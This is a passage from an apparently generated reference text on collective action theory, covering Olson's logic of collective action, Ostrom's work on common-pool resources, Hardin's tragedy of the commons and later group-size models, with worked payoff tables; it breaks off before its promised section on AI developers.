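# Collective action and the commons: Olson, Ostrom and coordination among AI developers

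## Collective goods, shared resources and free riding

Collective action is what people do together to get something they all want, such as a pay rise or a fishery that will still have fish in ten years. Social scientists study it largely because it so often fails to happen. In June 1989 the *New York Times* ran an article on Georges Bank, a fishing ground about 150 miles off the New England coast, where catches of cod, flounder and haddock had fallen to a quarter of their 1960s level. Everyone knew that overfishing was the cause, and everyone who fished there stood to lose if the stock ran out, but they could not agree on a remedy. As the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) recounted in *Reflections on the Commons*, members of Congress wanted a new law, although officials had enforced the existing one only erratically, and the fishers' representatives replied that the grounds would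 be in better shape if the government had never tried to regulate them.

The fishers were in a social dilemma, a situation in which each does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. A skipper who lands a smaller catch this season loses money immediately, and most of the fish he spares will end up in other people's nets. Herders, taxpayers and trade unions face versions of the same problem. Frontier AI developers, the companies building AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, may face it too. The last part of this reference covers them.

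### Four kinds of goods

How easily people can leave the work to others depends heavily on the kind of good they want. Economists classify goods by excludability, which is whether people who have not paid can be kept from using the good, and subtractability, which is whether one person's use leaves less for others. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson recognised only private goods, which are excludable and subtractable, and public goods, which are neither. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965. In 1977 the political scientists Elinor Ostrom and her husband Vincent combined the two criteria and identified a fourth kind, the common-pool resource.

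| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resources: a fishery, a groundwater basin | Public goods: national defence, a weather forecast |
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private goods: food, a car | Toll goods, also called club goods: a theatre, a private club |

A common-pool resource is hard to fence off, and the units that one user takes from it are no longer available to others. A collective good is one that nobody can feasibly withhold from any member of the group once it has been provided. Economists usually call this a public good too, which causes some confusion because the economist Mancur Olson defined it by the difficulty of exclusion alone. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) said explicitly that a collective good need not be one that people can share without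 using it up. His definition therefore covers the whole top row of the table.

Olson also pointed out that a good is collective only in relation to a particular group. A parade is a collective good for everyone who lives in the tall buildings along its route, but a private good for visitors who can see it only by buying a seat in the stands.

The table makes the categories look more distinct than they are. The Ostroms treated both properties as matters of degree, and Paniagua and Rayamajhee (2020) stress in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* that both depend on technology and institutions, and so can change over time. Anyone with an aerial could watch a television broadcast, for example, until engineers learned to scramble the signal. People who can change how easily they exclude others can therefore change the collective action dilemma they face.

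### Providing a good and overusing it

Somebody has to dig an irrigation canal and keep it clear, and somebody has to decide who takes how much water. Ostrom separated these two problems in *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, the second chapter of *Governing the Commons* (1990), by distinguishing the resource system, here the canal, from the resource units that people draw from it, here cubic metres of water. Farmers share the canal, so if one of them mends a broken gate, all of them benefit, including those who did not help. They cannot share the water in the same way, because water that one farmer spreads on his field is no longer available to the others.

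Maintaining the canal is therefore a problem of provision, like paying for national defence, and the same reasoning about collective goods applies. Taking water from it is a problem of overuse. Unlike a weather forecast, which nobody can overuse, a fishery can be destroyed if fishers take so many fish that the stock no longer replaces itself. A renewable resource lasts as long as average withdrawals do not exceed the average rate of replenishment.

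The two problems affect each other. Farmers who think the water is shared unfairly may refuse to help clean the canal, and if the canal stops working, there is no water to share. Users may also have to decide who gets which place, as when some fishing spots are better than others. In *The nature of common pool resource problems*, Gardner, Ostrom and Walker likened that task to matching students with colleges. They concluded that the "commons problem" is really a family of related problems that need separate analysis.

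### Free riding in numbers

Free riding means enjoying a collective good without contributing a share towards it. It tempts people even when the good is well worth having. Suppose, for example, that four households live on a lane that floods, and each must either put 10 dollars towards drainage or keep the full amount. Every dollar spent produces two dollars' worth of benefit, spread evenly over the four households, so each gains 50 cents from any dollar that anyone pays.

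| Other households that pay | A household that pays ends with | A household that keeps its money ends with |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | $10 |
| One | $10 | $15 |
| Two | $15 | $20 |
| All three | $20 | $25 |

Whatever its neighbours do, a household ends up five dollars better off by keeping its money. If all four do so, each ends with 10 dollars and a wet lane, when each could have had 20. By holding back 10 dollars, a free rider gains five but costs the other three households five each, or 15 in total. This assumes that each household cares only about its own dollars, decides once, and cannot make its payment depend on anyone else's.

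The philosopher David Hume described this problem in the eighteenth century. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, he wrote, but among a thousand, each will look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. Olson's example was the state. Citizens may be deeply patriotic, and nearly all of them benefit from law and order, yet no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions instead of compulsory taxes.

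### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the assurance game

Game theorists usually study social dilemmas in a two-player version, the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the story behind the name. After a bank robbery, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both keep silent, the prosecutor can convict them only of a minor offense. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and fare worse than if both had kept silent.

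Ostrom illustrated the commons problem with two herders who share a meadow. Each can hold back, grazing no more than half the animals the meadow can support, or graze as many as he can sell at a profit. The table gives the first herder's profit, then the second's.

| | Second herder holds back | Second herder overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **First herder holds back** | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| **First herder overgrazes** | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

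If his neighbour holds back, a herder earns 11 by overgrazing and 10 by holding back. If his neighbour overgrazes, he earns 0 by overgrazing and −1 by holding back. Overgrazing is better by one unit either way, so both herders overgraze and both get nothing. Trust does not change this. If a herder believes his neighbour will hold back with probability *p*, he expects 11*p* − 1 from holding back and 11*p* from overgrazing, so overgrazing is better even when he is certain that his neighbour will hold back.

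If a herder who overgrazes while his neighbour keeps to half loses standing in the village, and he minds this as much as losing three units of profit, his payoff falls from 11 to 8. No other payoff changes.

| | Second herder holds back | Second herder overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **First herder holds back** | 10, 10 | −1, 8 |
| **First herder overgrazes** | 8, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is an assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate only if he is confident that the other will. A herder now does best to hold back if his neighbour does, since he gets 10 rather than 8, but he still does best to overgraze if his neighbour overgrazes. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and the worse one of mutual overgrazing, and which one occurs depends on what each herder expects the other to do. Holding back is worth 11*p* − 1 as before, but overgrazing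 is worth only 8*p*, so a herder should hold back if he thinks the chance that his neighbour will is greater than one in three.

The two games can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because herders in an assurance game who do not trust each other will strip the meadow as thoroughly as herders in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In an assurance game, it may be enough for each side to see convincing evidence that the other intends to cooperate. Such evidence does not remove the incentive to cheat in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with a fine or by making the players meet repeatedly, so that a player who cheats now loses the others' cooperation later.

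An assurance game can go wrong even among people who trust each other, because they may all want a rule but fight over which one. The political scientist Robert Bates, whose argument Ostrom took up, noted that there may be several good outcomes and that they need not reward everyone equally.

### Hardin's tragedy of the commons

The best-known statement of the overuse problem is "The Tragedy of the Commons", which the ecologist Garrett Hardin published in *Science* in 1968. The essay was mainly about human population growth. Hardin took the example that made it famous, a shared pasture, from lectures that William Forster Lloyd gave at Oxford in the 1830s. Long before Lloyd, Aristotle remarked that people take least care of what they hold in common. The economist H. Scott Gordon had also applied much the same reasoning to fisheries in 1954.

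Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. If the animal brings in 100 dollars and does 150 dollars' worth of harm to a pasture that ten herders share, its owner gains 100 dollars and loses only 15, so he buys another. The other nine reason the same way, and they all keep adding animals until the grass is gone. Hardin thought that no individual could escape this through good sense alone, and he called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He compared this to laws against bank robbery, which citizens pass even though each of them might like to rob a bank.

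That phrase leaves room for many arrangements, but in 1978 Hardin narrowed them to two, private enterprise and socialism. William Ophuls argued that only a government with strong coercive powers could avert the tragedy, while Robert J. Smith argued that the only way to avoid it was to replace common property with private property.

Ostrom (1990) used the herders to show that both remedies need more than their advocates allowed for. If a central authority imposes a two-unit fine for overgrazing and never makes a mistake, a herder who overgrazes alone gets 9 instead of 11, restraint is always the better choice, and both herders earn 10. But if the authority judges correctly only 70% of the time, it misses some offenders and fines some of the innocent. A herder who overgrazes then expects to pay 1.4 in fines, and one who holds back expects to pay 0.6. Overgrazing is again the better choice,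 yielding 9.6 rather than 9.4 if the neighbour holds back and −1.4 rather than −1.6 if the neighbour overgrazes. Both herders therefore overgraze and end at −1.4, worse off than with no authority. With these payoffs, the authority has to be right more than 75% of the time to do any good, and this calculation excludes the cost of running it.

Dividing the meadow can leave each herder more exposed to local drought. Where rain falls unevenly, one half may be lush this year and bare the next, so a herder confined to his own half can be ruined by a drought he could have survived on the shared meadow. The two could trade fodder or insure each other, but they would have to set up and pay for these arrangements, and they would also need fences. It is unclear what dividing a fish stock would even mean, since fish swim across any boundary.

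In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) wrote that the biggest mistake in his essay of thirty years earlier was leaving out the word "unmanaged". He now held that ruin was inevitable only where anyone could use the commons freely, and that a managed commons might work or fail. Yet he still described management as either socialism or free enterprise. In an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, he noted that some English villages had saved their common pastures by "stinting", a custom that limited the number of animals each herdsman could graze, and he classed this as the logical equivalent of socialism. The label is odd, because herdsmen can observe such a limit among themselves without a central government and without dividing the pasture into private plots.

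### Olson and Ostrom

Mancur Olson (1932–1998) grew up on a farm in North Dakota, studied at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and took a doctorate in economics at Harvard. He taught at Princeton and then, for most of his career, at the University of Maryland. *The Logic of Collective Action* began as his Harvard thesis, and he named the game theorist Thomas Schelling as its most helpful critic. In it he disputed an assumption he found nearly everywhere in the social sciences, that people with a common interest will act together to further it, much as a single person acts to further his own. American political scientists had built a "group theory" of politics on this idea, and Olson saw it in Marx's account of class struggle too. He argued that a group will not necessarily act even if every member is rational and wants the same thing, and that large groups will fail to act unless somebody coerces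 the members or rewards them individually for taking part.

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) first studied a shared resource in her doctoral dissertation. She grew up in Los Angeles and wanted to take a doctorate in economics at the University of California there, but the department discouraged her because she lacked the mathematics. Her school advisers had steered her away from anything past algebra and geometry because she was a girl. She went into political science instead and wrote her dissertation, finished in 1965, on a groundwater basin under the coastal cities of Los Angeles County, where users were pumping so much that seawater had begun to seep in. In *Elinor Ostrom*, an autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, she recalled that she did not know at the time that she was studying a common-pool resource. Indiana University hired her husband as a professor and later hired her to teach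 an introductory course. She spent some fifteen years there comparing police forces, and never found a department of more than a hundred officers that did better at patrol or criminal investigation than one of 25 to 50.

In the 1980s Elinor Ostrom returned to studying the commons and began collecting case studies by anthropologists, economists and others who had not read one another's work. This research led to *Governing the Commons*, and in 2009 she became the first woman to win the Nobel prize in economics. She rejected the belief, shared by advocates of state control and of private property, that the users of a common resource are helpless until an outsider changes the rules for them. The prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma cannot change their situation because they are in jail, she noted, but fishers and herders often can change theirs. Her book examines groups that did so, groups that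 tried and failed, and eight features that the lasting arrangements shared.

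## Olson's argument, step by step

Olson modeled a failing group on a market with thousands of small sellers. Every farmer who grows a crop would like its price to be higher, and the price would rise if they all grew less. But a farmer who cuts back on his own barely changes the price and has less to sell. So nobody cuts back, and together they may grow so much that all of them earn less. Economists already took this for granted when Olson was writing. He asked why anyone expected the same farmers to behave differently when they could raise the price by lobbying for a tariff instead of growing less. A farmer bears the expense of his lobby dues alone, but any tariff the lobby wins raises the price for every grower, including those who paid nothing.

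Olson argued that a sensible farmer will not pay for a lobby just because he can see that there will be none if everybody holds back. He compared the farmer to a firm in a competitive market. Each firm can see that prices will fall if all of them increase output, but this foresight does not keep prices up, because among thousands of firms nobody notices what one of them does, so nobody changes plans in response.

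Five firms would notice, though, and Olson thought that very small groups do sometimes provide themselves with a collective good. In his first chapter, he used a few lines of algebra to work out when this happens.

### What one member will pay for

T is the amount of the collective good, and C is the total cost of providing it, which rises with T. The good is worth V_g to the group and V_i to a member, i. The ratio F_i = V_i/V_g is the fraction of the group's gain that goes to this member. Olson's example was a group of property owners lobbying for a tax rebate. Here T is the rebate per dollar of assessed value, and V_g is T multiplied by the assessed value of all their property. Someone who owns a tenth of that property has an F_i of 0.1.

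Now suppose that one member pays for the good entirely by himself. His advantage, after paying, is

A_i = V_i − C = F_i V_g − C

If he buys any at all, he should keep buying for as long as a little more of the good is worth more to him than it costs. Setting the derivative of A_i with respect to T to zero, with F_i constant, gives the point where he stops:

F_i (dV_g/dT) = dC/dT

The left side is his share of the group's extra gain, and the right side is the extra cost. A member who receives a fifth of the gain therefore stops spending when one more dollar would still bring the group about five dollars.

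This tells him how much to buy but not whether to buy anything, because the first unit of a collective good is usually expensive. A lobby has to rent an office and hire staff before it wins a single concession. He must therefore also check that his total gain exceeds the total cost, or V_i > C. Dividing both sides by V_g gives

F_i > C/V_g

A member's fraction of the group's gain has to be larger than the cost of the good as a fraction of that gain. Olson presumed that if any member passes this test, the group will get at least some of the good.

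An invented example shows how the two conditions work together. Let V_g = 100√T dollars, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and let C = 12 + 10T dollars, which is 12 to start and 10 for each unit. The group does best where 50/√T = 10, at T = 25, which is worth 500 dollars and costs 262. A member acting alone stops where F × 50/√T = 10, at T = 25F².

If his share is 0.4, he buys 4 units. They cost him 52 dollars and are worth 80 to him, so he gains 28 dollars. In a group of five equal members, each has a share of 0.2. The best amount for each to buy would be one unit, but it costs 22 dollars and is worth only 20 to him. So nobody buys anything, although 25 units would have made the group 238 dollars better off in total.

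### Why provision falls short

Olson pointed out that the members' separate purchases add up to less than the group's best amount, even though their fractions add up to one. Whatever one member buys goes to all the others too, so they buy less. If two members have equal shares and one of them buys 6.25 units, the other already has as much as he would have bought for himself and adds nothing. The pair ends up with a quarter of the amount that would be best for them.

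The next table gives the same calculation for equal groups of different sizes.

| Equal members | Share of each | Units one member would want | Worth to him | Cost to him | Does he buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 25 | $500 | $262 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.50 | 6.25 | $125 | $74.50 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.78 | $55.56 | $39.78 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.56 | $31.25 | $27.63 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1 | $20 | $22 | No |
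| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | $5 | $14.50 | No |

As the group grows, members would buy less, and once each member's share falls below about 0.22, they buy nothing. The table assumes that the group's total gain stays the same however many people share it, an assumption that later economists disputed.

Olson added a third effect, the effort and money it takes to organise. When no single member will pay, people have to find one another, bargain over who gives what, and perhaps hire staff. Larger groups need more effort and money for this, much of it before they obtain anything. A group that has already organised for some other purpose therefore starts with an advantage.

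Members can reach the full 25 units if each one's share of the cost of every extra unit equals his share of its benefit. A member with a share of 0.4 would then pay 4 dollars a unit instead of 10, and would want more units until 0.4 × 50/√T = 4, which is at T = 25. A member with a share of 0.1 would pay one dollar a unit and also choose 25. Under any other division, somebody's share of the cost exceeds his share of the benefit, and in a voluntary group he will stop contributing too soon. Olson saw this on farms where landlord and tenant split the crop. A tenant who supplies all the fertiliser but keeps only half the harvest uses too little of it. The remedy is to split the fertiliser bill in the same proportion as the crop.

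### The "exploitation" of the great by the small

Members seldom benefit equally. Suppose that one member of a group of seven has a share of 0.4 and the other six have 0.1 each, with the same costs as before. The large member buys 4 units for 52 dollars, paying the whole cost for 40% of the benefit. Each of the others gets 20 dollars' worth free and adds nothing, since none would have wanted more than a quarter of a unit at his own expense. The large member stops at 4 units because a fifth would cost him 10 dollars and bring him only 9.40, though it would bring the group 23.60.

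Olson called this a tendency towards the "exploitation" of the great by the small, in quotation marks because he meant a mismatch between burdens and benefits, not a moral wrong. The small members would not gain from a more equal group, however, because with seven equal shares of about 0.14, nobody would buy anything. He suggested that the same tendency might explain why large countries carry so much of the cost of alliances such as NATO.

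The large member could threaten to buy less unless the others contribute, but Olson doubted that they would believe him, since he has the most to lose from a smaller supply. In this example, he does have the most to lose if he stops buying altogether, which would cost him $28 and each of the others $20. But if he cut back from 4 units to 3, he would lose about $10.70 in benefits and save $10 in costs, so he would be only about $0.70 worse off, while each small member would lose about $2.70. Olson's argument leaves out the money the large member saves, so it understates his bargaining power when the threatened cut is small. Olson also argued that the large member has little to gain from bargaining, because the most that anyone can extract from a small member is small.

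He conceded that the simple model exaggerates the imbalance. A member who has spent heavily on the good has less income left and values that income more, while those who received the good for free are in effect richer and may want to buy some more of it.

### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson used this reasoning to divide groups into three classes. In a *privileged* group, at least one member gains enough from the good to provide some of it alone, as the member with a share of 0.4 does. Such a group will probably get some of the good without any organisation. Its members may still go without for a while if each waits for another to provide it, but Olson thought they were unlikely to all keep making that mistake.

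In an *intermediate* group, nobody gains enough to act alone, but each member notices whether the others are contributing. If the five equal members agree to share the cost of 25 units, for example, each pays 52.40 dollars for something worth 100 dollars to him. If one drops out, each of the other four must pay 65.50 dollars, and they may well give up too. A member who foresees this may keep paying, or he may gamble that the others will carry on without him. Olson held that theory could not settle which would happen. He was sure only that such a group gets nothing without some coordination, even if only tacit.

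In a *latent* group, no member's conduct noticeably affects any other member. Suppose 5,000 people each pay $52.40. If one of them stops, the others' bills rise by about one cent, which gives them no reason to react. No member therefore has a reason to keep paying. Olson called such groups "latent" because they have a capacity to act that they can use only if something other than the good itself motivates their members.

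No fixed number of members separates an intermediate group from a latent one. A group can be larger and still succeed if one member is very interested, or if it wants something that costs very little relative to its value. The boundary also depends on what people can find out about each other. An association that publishes the names of members who have paid makes defaulters easier to notice, and Olson counted such arrangements when judging how noticeable a member's conduct was. He knew of no group that had done much more to make conduct noticeable than improve information. The economist Roger Congleton (2015) goes further in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, arguing that politics, technology and culture help determine how many privileged and latent groups a society contains.

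Olson could have made his theory impossible to refute by defining a small group as one that succeeds in providing for itself. He refused to for that reason, and instead made the empirical claim that the collective goods large groups want cost more than any one member's small share of the benefit. He admitted one possible exception. Suppose a good is so cheap that one member of a small group would pay for it, and millions of people then join the group without raising the good's cost. The large group will still have the good, but only in the original small amount, which is far less than the best amount for so many people.

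### Inclusive and exclusive groups

Olson argued that lobbies usually welcome new members, while firms seldom welcome new competitors, because the two groups seek different kinds of benefit. If a lobby wins a tax cut for its industry, one more firm can benefit without leaving less for the others, and it may help with the expenses. Olson called this an inclusive collective good. A high price that firms maintain by restricting output is an exclusive collective good, because customers will buy only so much at that price, and each sale by one firm leaves less for the others to sell.

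The same firms can therefore want as many allies as possible when lobbying for a tariff, but fewer rivals when trying to sell at a higher price. Olson saw the same ambivalence in trade unions that preached working-class solidarity while using apprenticeship rules to keep newcomers out of their trade.

Olson's exclusive goods have both properties that define a common-pool resource. Skippers on a fishing ground therefore resemble firms sharing a market, since each would be better off if some of the others left.

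An exclusive group wants fewer members, but it usually needs all its existing members to cooperate. A lobby can succeed even if some firms in the industry don't take part. A price agreement is more fragile, because a firm outside it can expand at the new high price and, unless its costs rise steeply, take most of the customers. This gives each firm a reason to hold out and demand most of the gain in return for its consent. Olson therefore expected more bargaining and mutual suspicion in exclusive groups than in inclusive ones.

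The share F_i also affects whether a firm will cut its output to raise the price. Suppose that production costs nothing, that a firm expects no reaction from its rivals, and that a 1% fall in the industry's output raises the price by 4%. A firm with a quarter of the market can cause that fall by cutting its own output by 4%. It then sells 4% less at a price 4% higher, which roughly breaks even, so a firm with a smaller share has no reason to cut. With a thousand equal firms, none would cut its output unless the percentage rise in price were at least a thousand times the percentage fall in total output.

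### Selective incentives

Members of a latent group get the good whether or not they contribute, so only an incentive that treats contributors differently from non-contributors can get them to act. Olson called this a selective incentive, which can be either a penalty for not contributing or a reward for contributing. The most familiar example is the prosecution of people who evade taxes. A union that makes membership a condition of employment also uses a selective incentive.

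The incentive has to be worth more than what a member gains by not contributing. On the flooding lane, a household came out 5 dollars ahead by not paying, so any fine above 5 dollars would have made paying the better choice. In a latent group, a member gets back practically nothing from his own contribution, so the penalty or reward has to be worth more than the full contribution.

Respect and friendship, like money, can motivate people to contribute to a group. Members of a small club can snub someone who leaves the work to others and praise someone who does his part. Olson counted such treatment as a selective incentive because it is directed at individuals, and he saw it as a second advantage of small groups over large ones. It is weaker in a large group, where people cannot all know one another and have little reason to resent conduct that makes no noticeable difference to them. He remarked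 that the most productive farmer in a farming community usually has the highest standing, although he does more than anyone else to push the price down.

A large group can still use social pressure if it is a federation of small ones. The national body offers some service to its local branches, which gives them a reason to support it, and members of each branch press one another to pay. Olson gave less weight to mass-media campaigns. Propaganda might in time create similar pressure among strangers, but somebody has to pay for it, and a group that has not yet organised has no funds.

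In a 1971 appendix, Olson considered other writers' suggestion that a political entrepreneur, a leader who profits from organising others, might solve the problem. In a small group, members may trust the entrepreneur to propose a fair division of the cost, or he may be good at guessing who is bluffing. He cannot bargain a latent group into contributing, because each member would still gain by refusing, but he can invent a new selective incentive.

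### Lobbies as by-products

Olson's argument implies that members of large groups will not pay for lobbying, yet some large groups have powerful lobbies. He explained this with what he called the by-product theory, which holds that people join these organisations for other reasons. He offered American unions, medical societies and farm bureaus as evidence. An organisation that only lobbies cannot legally force anyone to join, and it has nothing to sell. One that also bargains with employers may be able to make membership compulsory, and one that sells insurance can restrict its policies to members. Either can then use part of its income to pay for a lobby.

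Suppose a farmers' association can insure a barn for 70 dollars a year, and the policy is worth 100 dollars to the farmer. The association can charge him 90 dollars, spend 20 of that on lobbying, and still leave him 10 dollars better off than if he went uninsured. He will join even if he has no interest in the lobbying. *Olson's Logic of Collective Action at fifty* (Pecorino, 2015) describes the mechanism as a firm that sells a private good and uses the profits to provide a public good.

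The scheme collapses if another insurer offers the same policy for 70 dollars. Olson acknowledged that an association therefore needs some advantage that competitors cannot match. It might have a degree of monopoly, or its lobbyists might win tax concessions for its insurance business. He also concluded that since members stay for the insurance, the leaders can take political positions that many of them dislike. A lobby's large membership is therefore poor evidence that people support its policies.

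Privileged and intermediate groups can lobby without selective incentives. Olson thought that most industries contain few enough firms to organise voluntarily, and that this largely explained why business was so well represented under majority rule. Consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers had interests at least as pressing but no comparable lobby. In *collective action*, his entry in the second edition of *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, published ten years after his death, Olson (2008) added that some groups have less access to selective incentives than others. The unemployed, for example, cannot make membership of an organisation a condition of employment, and they have no workplace to picket. He concluded that collective action tends to favour people who are already well established.

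### Rationality, altruism and bargaining

Olson assumed that everyone in the group agrees on what it wants and how to get it. He knew this was unrealistic, but it strengthened his conclusion, because a group that fails under perfect agreement is unlikely to do better when its members disagree. He also assumed that people are rational, meaning they choose effective means to their ends.

The algebra also assumes self-interest, since each member counts only his own share of the gain. But Olson claimed that his argument about latent groups does not need this assumption. He wrote that even a farmer who put other farmers' welfare above his own would not cut his output, because nobody would notice the benefit. He compared such a sacrifice to fighting a flood with a pail.

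His own formulas do not support this. A member who cared about everyone's gain as much as his own would in effect have an F_i of 1, and in the worked example he would buy all 25 units. A benefit of one cent to each of a million people is worth 10,000 dollars in total, whether or not any of them notices it. Olson's claim therefore also assumes that people disregard effects too small to perceive. He defended a similar idea in a footnote on voting, using the analogy that pressure on a hand hurts in a tightening vice but not in a handshake. He argued that millions of people who would never give money to a party will vote for it because the cost of voting is too small for them to notice.

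Olson did not deny that people have moral motives. In his theory, guilt works as a selective incentive, since only those who fail to contribute feel it. But he declined to use such motives to explain any of his cases, partly because nobody can prove why a person acted, so an appeal to conscience could explain away any counterexample. He accepted that his theory explains little about charities, religious bodies or people who work for lost causes. He also allowed that believers in a utopia might rationally contribute to a very large movement, because they expect an infinite benefit, and even a tiny share of that would be worth more than any dues.

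The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists motives that encourage or discourage people from contributing. Many want to think well of themselves and be well regarded by others, which makes them more willing to contribute than Olson's model predicts. Many also hate being the "sucker" whose efforts others exploit, and this can stop them from contributing even when they would benefit from doing so.

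Olson's remaining assumption was that each member decides independently, which he recognised fits small groups least well. The table above shows the shortfalls that result when members don't negotiate. In the *New Palgrave* entry, Olson wrote that two firms with equal stakes would have an incentive to keep bargaining until they reached the best outcome for both. He had been less hopeful in the 1971 appendix. Members lose something every day they haggle, and a member who has threatened never to take part may have to carry out the threat to be believed next time. By the time they agree, circumstances may have changed and they may have to start again. He therefore thought that even small groups would often end up with too little of the good, or none.

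## How later models changed Olson's result about group size

Olson claimed that a larger group gets less of a collective good, or none at all, and falls further short of the amount that would be best for it. The worked example of equal members supported both claims, but only because it held the group's total gain fixed. The total gain from a weather forecast grows with the number of listeners, because extra listeners take nothing away from the others.

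### Goods that newcomers do not use up

Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, separated two effects of adding members, congestion and an income effect. With congestion, newcomers use up part of the good, so each member gets less for their money and has less reason to give. The income effect works in the opposite direction. When a newcomer pays for some of the good, the existing members can pay less and are in effect richer. If richer people want more of the good, the existing members will cut their payments by less than the newcomer gives, so the total rises.

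Suppose each member has 100 dollars and wants total contributions to the good to equal a fifth of the sum of his own money and what the others give. When the others give one more dollar, he cuts his own contribution by 80 cents.

| Members | Each gives | Total provided | Best total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20 |
| 2 | $11.11 | $22.22 | $40 |
| 10 | $2.44 | $24.39 | $200 |
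| 100 | $0.25 | $24.94 | $2,000 |

The total rises towards 25 dollars but never exceeds it, while the best amount grows with every new member. A larger group therefore gets slightly more of the good but falls much further short of the best amount.

Olson had noticed the income effect when he discussed large and small members, but Chamberlin pointed out that Olson's argument about group size left it out. That argument in effect assumed that each member would cut his payment by a full dollar for every dollar the others gave. When Chamberlin included the income effect, he found that provision rises with group size for the goods Olson called inclusive and falls for those Olson called exclusive.

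### A critical mass

Sociologists doubted Olson's result because studies of American campuses in the 1960s had found more demonstrations at larger universities, and because the biggest social movements came from the biggest constituencies. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) argued that the effect of group size depends on how the cost of the good to the people who act varies with the number who enjoy it. Lobbying for a tax loophole, for example, may cost the same whether the loophole benefits one company or a thousand, even though the larger loophole costs the treasury more.

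Olson's conclusion holds if the cost of a good rises in proportion to the number of people who share it. A professor who buys a 500-dollar computer terminal for a department of ten gets a tenth of its use, so she would have to value the whole of it at more than 5,000 dollars. In a department of a hundred, she would have to value it at more than 50,000. But the users of a computer centre might want a connection to an outside network, which has one fee for any number of users. If one user in a hundred has both the interest and the grant money to pay the whole fee, about 10% of centres with ten users will contain such a person, compared with 63% of those with a hundred and practically all of those with a thousand.

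Larger groups may even need fewer contributors. Oliver and Marwell imagined users pooling money for a $125 software package, with the average user willing to give $5. If all users would give the same amount, it takes 25 of them, whatever the size of the group. If a few would give much more than the rest, a group of 100 can raise the money from its 15 most generous members, a group of 1,000 from nine and a group of 10,000 from seven. These contributors still have to find one another, but Oliver and Marwell thought they often would. Rich people tend to know other rich people, and the residents whom a planned expressway would hurt most live close together.

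The calculation takes each person's willingness to give as fixed. It assumes that each of the ten willing users in a centre of a thousand would pay for the network connection without waiting for another to do it first. Game theorists call the problem of people waiting for each other to act the volunteer's dilemma. Oliver and Marwell observed that somebody nearly always phones the power company about an outage, however many homes are dark. But suppose the effort of calling outweighs a fifth of the benefit each household gets from restored power, and that all households call with the same probability, set so that none would do better by changing its own. The chance that nobody calls is then 4% with two households and about 17% with ten. Battaglini and Palfrey (2025), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, studied a version in which the effort of acting differs between people and each person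 knows only their own. The chance that someone acts may still fall as the group grows, but the average member is never worse off, because each is less likely to be the one who has to act.

### Groups that compete

Lobbies usually have opponents, and Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled groups that compete for a prize, with each group's chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort. To isolate the effect of group size, they left out the rare member who would pay for everything. Their result depends on how fast the cost of each extra hour of work rises as a member does more, measured by the elasticity of marginal cost. If the elasticity is zero, the tenth hour costs a member the same as the first, and if it is one, doubling his hours doubles the cost of the next hour.

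If 40 people compete with 10 for a prize that the winners divide equally, each of the 40 stands to win only a quarter as much as each of the 10. If the elasticity is one, each of the 40 therefore makes a quarter of the effort, but there are four times as many of them, so the two groups are equally likely to win. With a higher elasticity, each of the 40 makes more than a quarter of the effort, so the larger group is more likely to win. The table shows the chance that the 40 win, calculated from Esteban and Ray's equations.

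| Elasticity of marginal cost | Winners divide the prize | Every winner enjoys the whole prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 61% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 61% | 72% |

The smaller group has the advantage only when the winners must divide the prize and the elasticity is below one. Esteban and Ray thought this a special case, because people who give time have limited hours, and people who give money can seldom borrow freely to lobby. They expected broad coalitions in fights over welfare or job training, where poorer people mostly give time, and narrow ones in fights over tariffs and taxes, where contributions are mostly money.

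A larger group can win more often and still leave each member with less. With an elasticity of two, the group of 40 wins 61% of the time, but a member's expected share is about 1.5% of the prize, compared with 3.9% for a member of the small group. Esteban and Ray proved that when the winners divide the prize, members of larger groups always end up with less, even after accounting for the effort they save.

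The large group's advantage comes from spreading the work thinly, which fails if taking part requires some minimum effort, such as reading the appeal and finding out where to send the cheque. Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, added a small fixed cost of taking part. If sharing uses up enough of the good, each member's benefit drops below this fixed cost once the group is large enough, and the group provides nothing, as Olson had said.

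### Sum, weakest link and best shot

All these models add contributions together, so one member's dollar can replace another's. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways, and compared three rules.

Under the *sum* rule, the group gets the total of what its members give, as with money for drainage on the flooding lane. Each member can let the others pay because their dollars buy as much drainage as his.

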